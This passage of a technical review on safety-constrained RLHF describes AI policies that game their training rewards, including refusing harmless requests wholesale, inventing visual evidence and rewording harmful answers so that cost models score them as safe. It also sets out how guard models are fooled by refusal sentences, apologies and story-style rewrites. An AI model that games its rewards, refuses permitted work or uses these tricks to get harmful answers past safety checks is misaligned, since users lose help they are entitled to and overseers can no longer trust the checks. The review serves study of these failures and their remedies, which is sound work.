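| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
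| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF policy built on Llama3.2-3B closely resembles the invented example. Its average cost is −6.92, far below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model scores 23% of the policy's answers as harmful.

RePO does better on every safety measure in the table, including the one from GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. The two right-hand columns use different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often the cost model was wrong. RePO also raised Alpaca's average reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. We would expect a difference in this direction if the policy no longer gives up helpfulness to make safe answers look even safer.

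RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the positive part, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. For Llama3.2-3B, RePO trained the policy with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the released Beaver-v1 instead of retraining Safe RLHF with matching settings. Some of RePO's lead may come from these differences.

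The positive part may have a weakness, because it counts an answer with a cost of −0.1 as fully safe and so training does not push that cost any lower. In these experiments, however, the policies did not settle just below zero, since their average costs were lower than Safe RLHF's.

### Bounding the chance of breaking the limit

Developers can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose HC-RLHF to control this risk. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

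sample mean of c + K · (sample standard deviation of c) ≤ τ

Here K grows with the confidence that the developers ask for and shrinks as the samples get larger. The finished policy then has to pass a test on prompts that the developers kept out of training:

sample mean of c + t · (sample standard deviation of c) / √n ≤ τ

Here n is the number of test answers, and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". With the failure probability set to 10%, at most 10% of the time the algorithm returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

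This guarantee still allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. The costs in the example have a standard deviation of 5.6. With 1,000 test answers in the same proportions, the margin is about 0.23, so the upper bound is −2.97 and the policy narrowly fails a threshold of −3. With 4,000 answers, the margin shrinks to 0.11, the bound is −3.09 and the policy passes. A larger test makes it easier for this policy to pass because its average cost is below −3.

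The training constraint is stricter, because K is larger and a mix of very safe and very harmful answers has a large standard deviation. With batches of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts, the paper's formula gives a K of about 0.69. The left side for the example is then about +0.7, well over the limit. The safe answers can still offset the harmful ones, but they have to score lower to do so. If they move down to −14, the left side falls to about −3.5 and the constraint holds again, with the harmful fifth unchanged.

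In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. This is decent support for the guarantee, since a method with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all 30 trials only about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B at five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, although each result comes from a single run. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts, it preferred HC-RLHF on harmlessness in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF in 29%, with the rest tied.

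HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on pairwise comparisons, without the classification terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the position of zero. A threshold of 0 therefore doesn't mark the line between harmful and harmless answers, even when the policy is guaranteed to meet it with high confidence.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's entire distribution of costs with the starting model's, using a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD counts the policy as dominating the starting model if, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the policy's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any position.

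Full dominance is awkward to train for, so RAD uses a softer constraint. Let Q(q) be the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful:

average over q of max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) ≥ κ

The left side adds up the improvements and ignores positions where the policy got worse. κ is the improvement the developers require, and a weight λ again enforces the constraint.

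In this basic form, RAD still lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose half of the starting model's answers cost −8 and half cost +8. If training moves the safe half to −14 and leaves the harmful half unchanged, the average improvement is 3. The policy meets a κ of 3, and even dominates the starting model, without removing any harm.

A result in the paper implies that the basic RAD constraint is no stricter than the corresponding limit on average cost. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. If the average falls by κ, the improvements alone must total at least κ, which is enough to meet the RAD constraint.

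RAD becomes more useful when it gives the worst answers more weight. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the most harmful answers, up to a chosen share of the total. If that share is 20%, the average in the 80/20 example is +8, and no change to the safe answers can lower it. If harmful answers make up less than the chosen share, the average also includes some safe answers, which can partly offset the harmful ones. Under other weightings, making safe answers safer still lowers the measured cost, but by less than under a plain average.

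Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the policies with Safe RLHF at a matching threshold. According to the cost model used in training, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 92% for basic RAD and 97% for the CVaR version. The CVaR policy produced fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF even though its average cost was higher, as one would expect if Safe RLHF had lowered its average by making safe answers safer. The CVaR policy was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model.

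The difference was smaller when an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. It chose the CVaR policy over Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the CVaR policy's lead could be noise. A version with exponentially increasing weights did better, winning 28.0% and losing 19.9%. Basic RAD lost slightly more often than it won, which fits the argument that it adds little to an average limit.

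### Harmful answers that score below zero

RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD all rely on the learned score of each answer. Suppose the harmful fifth of answers in the example are reworded, and the cost model now scores them at −6 like the rest. The positive parts of the costs then average zero, the most harmful fifth scores as safe as the others, and the HC-RLHF test passes with no spread in the scores. One answer in five is still harmful, but the strict rule would also be satisfied, since every cost is below zero.

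A stricter constraint could even add to the pressure for such changes. RePO keeps raising λ, up to its cap, as long as the cost model scores any answers as harmful. A policy can eliminate those answers either by becoming safer or by shifting to harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. GPT-4o's ratings suggest that RePO's policies did become safer overall, but the ratings don't show how many of the remaining harmful answers had costs below zero.

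## What learned harmfulness models misread

Even before any policy trains against them, cost models and guard models score some harmless answers as harmful, often because of alarming words, and some harmful answers as safe because of their tone or form.

Many of these mistakes come from shortcut learning. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use any feature that usually accompanies a label to predict that label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that once a network finds such a feature, its decisions may depend entirely on it, even if the feature is an accident of how people assembled the data. For example, if nearly every training answer that mentions poison is harmful, a network can do well by detecting the word. It will then misclassify a vet's advice about a dog that has eaten rat poison as harmful. Test data from the same source won't expose the problem,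 because the shortcut works there too.

### Alarming words in harmless answers

The Safe RLHF cost model can score a refusal as harmful. In an example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a user wants sensitive information from government databases. The response refuses and calls social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) dangerous and unethical. The cost model gives this response a score of 0.70, and scores above zero count as harmful.

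It is less clear how common such errors are. In the paper's test on 1,000 labelled answers from the Safe RLHF test set, the cost model caught all 534 harmful answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 harmless ones. The researchers also had the Safe RLHF policy answer prompts from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts. People judged 221 of the answers to the harmless prompts appropriate, compared with 18 under the cost model. The combined score for both kinds of prompt was 0.07 using the cost model's judgments and 0.89 using people's.

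These figures are hard to reconcile with other measurements. They imply that the cost model matched about 58% of the safety labels, far less than Dai and colleagues measured for any of their cost models. Peng and colleagues found that the Beaver cost model scored about 91% of Beaver-v1's answers as safe, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that it passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy. The prompts differed, but a difference in scaling or threshold seems a likelier reason for such a large gap. A model that flags nearly everything may also have its zero point in the wrong place, rather than be reacting to particular words. The rates are therefore weak evidence, although the individual examples are still real errors.

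The paper also suggests that harmless answers can get positive costs because the ranking part of the loss overwhelms the safety labels. Suppose one harmless answer has a fixed cost of −0.9 and another harmless answer, slightly less safe, has a cost of C. Each comparison between them pushes C up, and each "harmless" label pushes it down. With two comparisons for every label, these balance at about C = +0.1, so the second answer counts as harmful.

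But the Safe RLHF loss does not have two comparisons for every label. Each pair contributes one comparison and a label for both answers, so the ratio for each answer is one to one. The pressures then balance where:

σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45

The less safe answer scores halfway between the safer one and zero, which is still on the harmless side. The ranking term alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and the training data is a more plausible cause.

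The evidence of word-level shortcuts in guard models is better, although most of it concerns prompts instead of answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) looked for words associated with each label in the training data of WildGuard, a widely used open guard model. In that data, harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. The researchers then built meaningless prompts from words associated with the harmful label. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of such words rose. Adding random words did not have this effect.

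The shortcut also worked in the other direction. When the researchers added words associated with the harmless label to 683 harmful prompts, WildGuard passed 20 of them and NemoGuard passed 135. Judging by their usual accuracy on this benchmark, the guards would have passed roughly 5 and 40 without the added words.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to cancel the effect of vocabulary on WildGuard's output. They shuffled each prompt to destroy its meaning but keep its vocabulary, ran WildGuard on the result, and subtracted some of that output from the original output. Applied at full strength to harmful-sounding words, this raised WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%. But it lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Applying the method to harmless-sounding words lowered precision and raised recall. Alarming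 words carry some information about harm, so discounting them removes some correct flags along with the mistaken ones.

A better remedy is to change the training data so that sensitive words no longer predict the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs of prompts that share a topic and sensitive vocabulary but differ in intent, with 155,769 harmless "twins" in its source pool. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes paired prompts, but its example contrasts making a bomb with making a cake. A guard can learn from that pair that "make" is harmless, but not that some questions about bombs are harmless too.

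Some recent guards rarely flag harmless text on standard tests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The best version in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged an average of 4.20% of answers across XSTest and OR-Bench, but several other versions flagged 14% to 15% of harmless prompts.

### Refusal language in harmful answers

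The errors that matter most for safety are harmful answers that a guard passes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one such error to how developers build training sets. Developers usually get harmless answers to harmful prompts from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and harmful answers from a model without safety training, which tends to comply. Refusal language and the harmless label therefore nearly always appear together.

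Feng and colleagues counted how often refusals are labeled harmless in two public datasets. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. GR-Train, the training data for a family of guards called GuardReasoner, contains 19,750 refusals, of which only 114 are labeled harmful.

We calculate from their counts that labeling every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful, without considering harm at all, would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. This shortcut would wrongly label a harmful answer harmless if it also contained a refusal, but training on this data would do almost nothing to correct that error in a guard.

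To test whether guards had learned the shortcut, the researchers inserted one of three refusal sentences into otherwise unchanged harmful answers, and used three neutral sentences as controls. The failure rate is the share of all harmful test answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The table shows the results for 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, with the sentence inserted at the start.

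| Guard | Harmful answers caught before the change | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
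| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard's 37.72% result is worse than it may look. It had caught only 67.38% of the harmful answers to begin with, so refusal language reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The control sentences had almost no effect, so WildGuard was reacting to the refusal rather than to an extra sentence.

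For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal sentences raised the failure rate only about two points more than the controls did. Much of their failure rate on this test may reflect a general sensitivity to small changes. But the test understates the problem for some guards. On a second test set, WildGuard's failure rate reached 59.39%, and the smaller Llama Guard 3's reached 39.09%, although that guard had caught only 48.73% of the harmful answers before the change. Smaller guards generally failed more often than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7 points on average.

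The two Nemotron guards at the bottom of the table learned from Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain a harm, offer other help or change the subject instead of simply refusing. Such answers make refusal a less useful shortcut for judging whether an answer is harmless. This is consistent with the two guards' low failure rates, but they differ from the other guards in more than their training data. Training the same model with and without such answers would be a cleaner test, but Feng and colleagues did not do this.

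Five of the guards also label whether an answer is a refusal. When refusal language changed one of these guards' verdicts on harm, it also changed the refusal label in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. Misclassifying the altered answers as refusals therefore does not fully explain the changed verdicts. In many cases, a guard still classified the answer as complying with the request but no longer classified it as harmful.

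Policies write such mixed answers even when no one inserts a sentence. Beaver-v1's answer about murder weapons was one, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reproduces a Safe RLHF answer that warns against money laundering before starting to explain it. Feng and colleagues did not test the Safe RLHF cost model, so whether that model has the same weakness is unknown. If a guard with this weakness supplied the training signal, it would favour mixed answers.

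### Removing the shortcut from a trained guard

Feng and colleagues then tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two Nemotron models, which needed little repair. They searched for the components that caused the shortcut among the attention heads, which move information between words, and the neurons in the layers between attention layers.

They kept the guard's weights fixed and trained an on/off switch for each component. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, and the switched-off set, when run by itself, had to reproduce the mistaken ones. A penalty kept the switched-off set small. For most guards, the training data contained 300 cases in which refusal language had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers. The researchers then permanently disabled the switched-off set, which made up between 0.7%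 and 8.6% of the components.

The repair cut the average failure rate across the seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's rate from 37.72% to 2.85%. It used only sentences at the start of an answer, but it also worked when the sentences came in the middle or at the end. It worked on answers from BeaverTails too, where the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%.

A low failure rate can be misleading, because a guard can only fail on answers that it first catches. Disabling neurons alone in WildGuard cut the failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful answers. By contrast, the researchers' main repair raised the share of harmful answers that the guards caught from 71.63% to 76.70% on average, and barely changed their ability to recognise real refusals.

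This is good evidence that the repair can remove most of a guard's reliance on the shortcut while leaving the guard effective. The repair was less effective on the GuardReasoner models, whose failure rates stayed at 11.70% and 8.51%. The tests after the repair used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so we don't know how well the repair works on other wording.

### Apologies and storytelling

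General-purpose language models used as safety judges have similar weaknesses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families. Each judge compared an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology, and was asked which was safer. The correct response was always a tie.

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic version. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. Command R was strongly biased against apologies, and Command R Plus had almost no bias.

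The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, which compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two policies when one apologises more. The order of the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points, but researchers can cancel that bias by showing each pair in both orders.

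When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. When a judge compared an answer with a longer version of itself, any sizeable bias usually favored the shorter one. They suggest that earlier studies found a preference for long answers because the longer answers in those studies also differed in quality.

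A judge could agree with people and still have these biases. The judges matched the majority of three human annotators 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models usually agreed more often, but they were not consistently harder to sway. This is because, as with WildGuard, a judge that detects apologies will agree with people without assessing safety if most safe answers in the test set contain an apology. A jury of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, was much more robust than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

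Changing the style of a whole answer can also hide harm from a classifier. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in different styles. A person then relabelled the rewritten answers without seeing the old labels. For the versions written as stories, all the new labels matched the old ones, so the harm was still plain to a human reader.

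Rewriting the answers as stories made three of the four classifiers miss more harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more, but it flagged more harmless answers. There were only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers and could be partly luck, but the HarmBench classifier's amounts to 12. Rewriting the answers as lists, by contrast, slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

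Guards show a similar pattern with requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that they flag bluntly worded requests more often and tend to miss the same requests in softer words.

### How much of the error is disagreement about harm

Some apparent mistakes occur because a guard and a test set define harm differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. On answers from the Safe RLHF data, Llama Guard 3 scored 45.2, WildGuard 64.2 and the best Qwen3Guard model 70.5. All three scored higher on BeaverTails, with 67.9, 84.4 and 86.6. F1 depends partly on how many answers in a test set are harmful, so the gap between the two test sets does not reflect difficulty alone.

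Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. Developers can count these cases as unsafe, in strict mode, or as safe, in loose mode. On the Safe RLHF answers, the best model scored 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. On a set of OpenAI prompts with more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The differences between modes come entirely from how the controversial cases were counted.

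The definitions of harm also differ. One Safe RLHF category covers discussions of divisive political topics, while Qwen3Guard's political category covers only deliberate falsehoods. A guard that passes a fair summary of a political dispute could therefore be correct under its own definition and still be marked wrong under the Safe RLHF labels.

Random labelling errors seem to matter less than these differences, at least for Qwen3Guard. Its developers used a larger model to correct noisy training labels, which raised one guard's average F1 on answers by less than a point.

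The same guard can err in opposite directions on different test sets. In the baseline test by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers and flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. But *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guards, found that the ShieldGemma models flag harmless content far more often than they miss harmful content. Developers who choose a guard based on one published error rate may therefore get the opposite kind of error on their own data.

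But disagreement about what counts as harmful cannot explain the effects of refusal language and storytelling. In those experiments, the researchers kept the harmful content and changed only its style or the wording around it. A guard with a stricter or looser definition of harm should have given the same verdict before and after the change.

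## Refusals that satisfy the cost model

A refusal rarely harms anyone, so a policy can lower its cost by refusing almost any prompt, including harmless ones. This can happen even if the cost model makes no mistakes.

### Why refusing pays

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and training increases r − λc, as in Safe RLHF. A refusal might have a reward of −1 and a cost of −6, while a useful answer has a reward of 3. The totals depend on how the cost model scores the useful answer:

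refusal: −1 + 6λ

useful answer, wrongly scored at +1: 3 − λ

useful answer, correctly scored at −4: 3 + 4λ

When λ is close to zero, the useful answer is ahead by about 4 points. If the cost model wrongly scores that answer at +1, the refusal overtakes it once 7λ exceeds 4, or λ exceeds about 0.57. If the cost model correctly scores it at −4, the refusal still overtakes it once λ exceeds 2. In general, the refusal wins when λ is larger than the gap in reward divided by the gap in cost.

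In the second case, the useful answer scores lower than the refusal only because the objective rewards the refusal for having a cost further below zero. If all costs below zero counted as zero, as in RePO, the correctly scored answer would beat the refusal at any λ. The wrongly scored answer would also beat the refusal over a wider range of λ, until λ reached 4.

The same λ applies to every prompt, so if the policy often gives harmful answers about weapons, λ rises and the policy may also refuse the question about cleaning products. If the policy refuses too much, its average cost will be far below the threshold, and λ will fall until useful answers score higher than refusals again. This protects against blanket refusal, but only while the policy still writes some useful answers for training to reinforce. A fixed weight on cost doesn't protect against it, and neither does a reward that consists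 only of a guard model's verdict.

Refusals are also easy for the policy to find during training. The policy has to learn to give useful answers topic by topic, because a good answer about cleaning products is useless to someone asking about tax. The same apology fits both questions, and each time it scores well, training makes it more likely on other prompts.

### Anthropic's evasive assistants

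Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem in 2022, when some of their policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They compared a policy's scores with those of answers that people had ranked. The policy scored near the top of the range in that data on prompts meant to provoke harm, but well inside it on ordinary requests. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

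The researchers attributed the problem partly to their labels. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers at each step of a conversation, which was a good way to explore bad behaviour. But after the first exchange, the data gave little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The model learned what to avoid, and it could avoid all of it with a short refusal. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

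Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

Their new method replaced people's harm labels with a short list of written principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. A language model then compared pairs of new answers, using one of 16 principles for each pair, and the researchers used its choices as the harmlessness data for reinforcement learning.

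The evaluation of the older kind of assistant, which was trained on human harm labels, shows how a harm score can hide evasiveness. The researchers used a separate model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The assistant became steadily less harmful by this score during training. Crowdworkers also compared answers and were told to prefer the more thoughtful one if both were equally harmless. The assistant's harmlessness rating from these comparisons fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspected that the assistant was becoming more evasive, which the predicted harm score did not penalise.

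The assistants trained on written principles were almost never evasive. But some overtrained versions were sometimes too harsh, and they told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most prompts meant to provoke harm. So a policy that doesn't refuse can still learn to give a stock answer.

The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%, because near-certain labels led to more extreme answers. They judged these changes mainly by reading samples, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

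### Training on a guard's verdict alone

An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from October 2025, measured the problem. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first. All the training prompts were harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, some plain and some disguised. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team kept only prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. This left about 6,700 examples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning.

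The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward also used a model that scores helpfulness:

- a safe answer that is not a refusal gets its helpfulness score
- a refusal gets its helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower
- an unsafe answer gets its helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower

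Two other models judged safety in the final test, and one of them, WildGuard, also counted refusals. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests.

| Mode | Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
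| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only policies reached nearly perfect safety by refusing almost everything in the test. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, and the report gives one refusal rate, 96.6%, for both types combined. Refusing a harmful request is often right, so this rate alone does not measure over-refusal.

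If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or nearly two-thirds. The same calculation for the reasoning mode gives at least 104, or about half. If the team counted refusals only on harmful prompts, we cannot infer anything about the benign ones.

The guard-only policies still answered some questions. In direct mode, their score went from 19.1% before training to 19.5% after on a mathematics competition, and from 26.4% to 25.8% on a coding benchmark. A policy that declined nearly every request would have scored close to zero. The collapse into refusal was probably limited to prompts that resembled the training data, and general tests of ability would not have revealed most of it.

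The hybrid reward made the policy much safer than the starting model and lowered its refusal rate, so the policy must have learned to answer many harmful requests safely without refusing. But this policy was less safe than the guard-only policy, by 13 percentage points in direct mode according to Qwen3-235B and by about 2 points according to WildGuard. The judges nearly agreed on the guard-only policies, perhaps because a plain refusal is easy to classify.

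A refusal penalty can be expected to reduce safety somewhat. Suppose a refusal scores −5, while a substantive answer scores −10 if the guard flags it and receives its helpfulness score if the guard passes it. If the helpfulness score would be 0, the policy does better by attempting an answer whenever the chance of a flag is below 50%. If it would be 5, that threshold rises to 67%. The refusal penalty therefore also determines how much risk of harm is worth taking. Further training can lower that risk by improving the answers, but the penalty still pushes the policy to attempt them.

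The penalty also depends on a classifier that recognises refusals. On WildGuard's test set, the version of Qwen3Guard used in training detected 98.4% of refusals, but 17% of the answers it flagged as refusals were not refusals. The penalty would therefore miss few ordinary refusals but would wrongly apply to some cautious answers.

### Rules that reward refusing

A developer can also write the reward as a set of explicit rules. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about images. The study doesn't test a learned cost model, but its explicit rules let us calculate exactly when refusing earns more reward than answering.

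Under their simplest rule, refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a benign request earns 1.5 points and refusing it loses 1.5. If p is the chance that a request is risky, the expected rewards are:

refuse: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

answer: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

These are equal when p is one-third, so a policy that is unsure should refuse even if the request is twice as likely to be benign as risky. For requests labelled ambiguous, a refusal scores 2 and an answer scores 0.5. The researchers made the rule lopsided to see how it would affect training.

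A second rule also compares the answer with a reference answer and gives points for shared words. A third adds points for naming things that appear in the image and subtracts points for words found in neither the reference nor a list of the image's contents. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with each rule. A much larger model then judged whether each answer was reward hacking, which included needless refusals, short stock refusals, and generic or overcautious answers. Justified refusals of risky requests did not count. The table gives the share of answers judged as hacking when the data contained only clearly benign and clearly risky requests.

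| Model size | Simplest rule | With reference answer | With reference answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models did better, but even the 32B model got worse under the simplest rule. The judge scored 54.9% of the model's answers lower than those the model had written before reinforcement learning. With the reference answer, this share was 26.4%. Including ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the simplest rule from 42.6% to 48.1%.

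Yao and colleagues also report that hacking was often even more common among answers whose reward had risen during training, which they take as evidence that training created new failures. But this measure does not show whether the model's earlier answer to the same question had the same fault, so the direct comparison of answers before and after training is better evidence that training did damage.

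The reference answer helped because a stock refusal shares few words with a normal answer to a harmless question. The second rule also changed the points for refusing, but only slightly. Without the word comparison, refusing would still score better than answering when the chance of risk was above 36%, compared with 33% under the first rule. So most of the improvement on these clear-cut requests probably came from the reference answer. This is encouraging for rule-based rewards, although the rules needed a risk label and a reference answer for every training example.

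To find out how quickly policies adopt a template, the researchers also built an extreme reward. It gave 5 points for one exact apology, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for long replies. The score did not depend on whether the request was risky.

The choice of training algorithm affects how far a policy follows a bad reward. In a comparison of three algorithms, GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, had hacking rates of 48% to 53%, depending on model size. RLOO had rates of 67% to 68%, and made 86.1% of the 8B model's answers to benign requests worse. DAPO's rate was 67.2% for the smallest model and 45.5% for the 8B model. But the reward in this comparison was given directly for using the template, so the rates don't show how often templates would appear under a realistic cost model.

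The third rule was meant to make answers depend on the image, but it increased hacking at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A policy could earn points by mentioning objects without using them to answer the question. The instructions for one of the study's judges include the example of a refusal that also says the image contains knives. On a separate set of chart questions, a policy could get a high reward for a correct answer supported by made-up visual evidence.

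Asking a vision-language model to judge whether the answer was grounded in the image worked better, lowering the hacking rate on the chart questions from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in it. This is plausible, but they tested the keyword check on safety questions and the model-based check on charts, so the different tasks may explain part of the difference.

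### Mixing in harmless prompts

The simplest way to discourage needless refusals is to also train on harmless prompts and reward useful answers to them. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* after an early experiment failed. In that experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model only on harmful prompts, with a moderation classifier supplying the reward. The reward soon levelled off, and the answers became much shorter.

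When the researchers asked the resulting policy how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might help someone injure another player. It then declined to explain and offered to discuss the rules of the game instead. For another version, the researchers had left some examples with blank reasoning in the data used before reinforcement learning. That policy skipped the reasoning and apologised.

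Their repaired method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), uses 2,000 prompts, of which between 10% and 90% are harmful. The moderation classifier scores answers to the harmful prompts, and a general reward model alone scores answers to the harmless ones. In the earlier example, this sets λ to zero on the question about cleaning products, so a refusal can no longer win by having a very low cost. The method works only if the developers know which training prompts are harmless.

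Half the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions. The others come from OR-Bench, which used language models to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound toxic, then kept those that models seemed likely to refuse. Including these prompts made TARS policies refuse less without making them less safe.

Raising the share of harmful prompts made the policies safer, but also made them refuse more and reason less. For most values of this share, TARS combined safety and compliance better than imitation training or the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. The researchers measured safety under four kinds of attack, and compliance on the harmless half of XSTest.

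XSTest resembles OR-Bench, so success on one after training on the other may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Kim and colleagues therefore also used 500 real user requests from the WildChat collection. On these requests, TARS policies achieved a better balance than two larger models defended by circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

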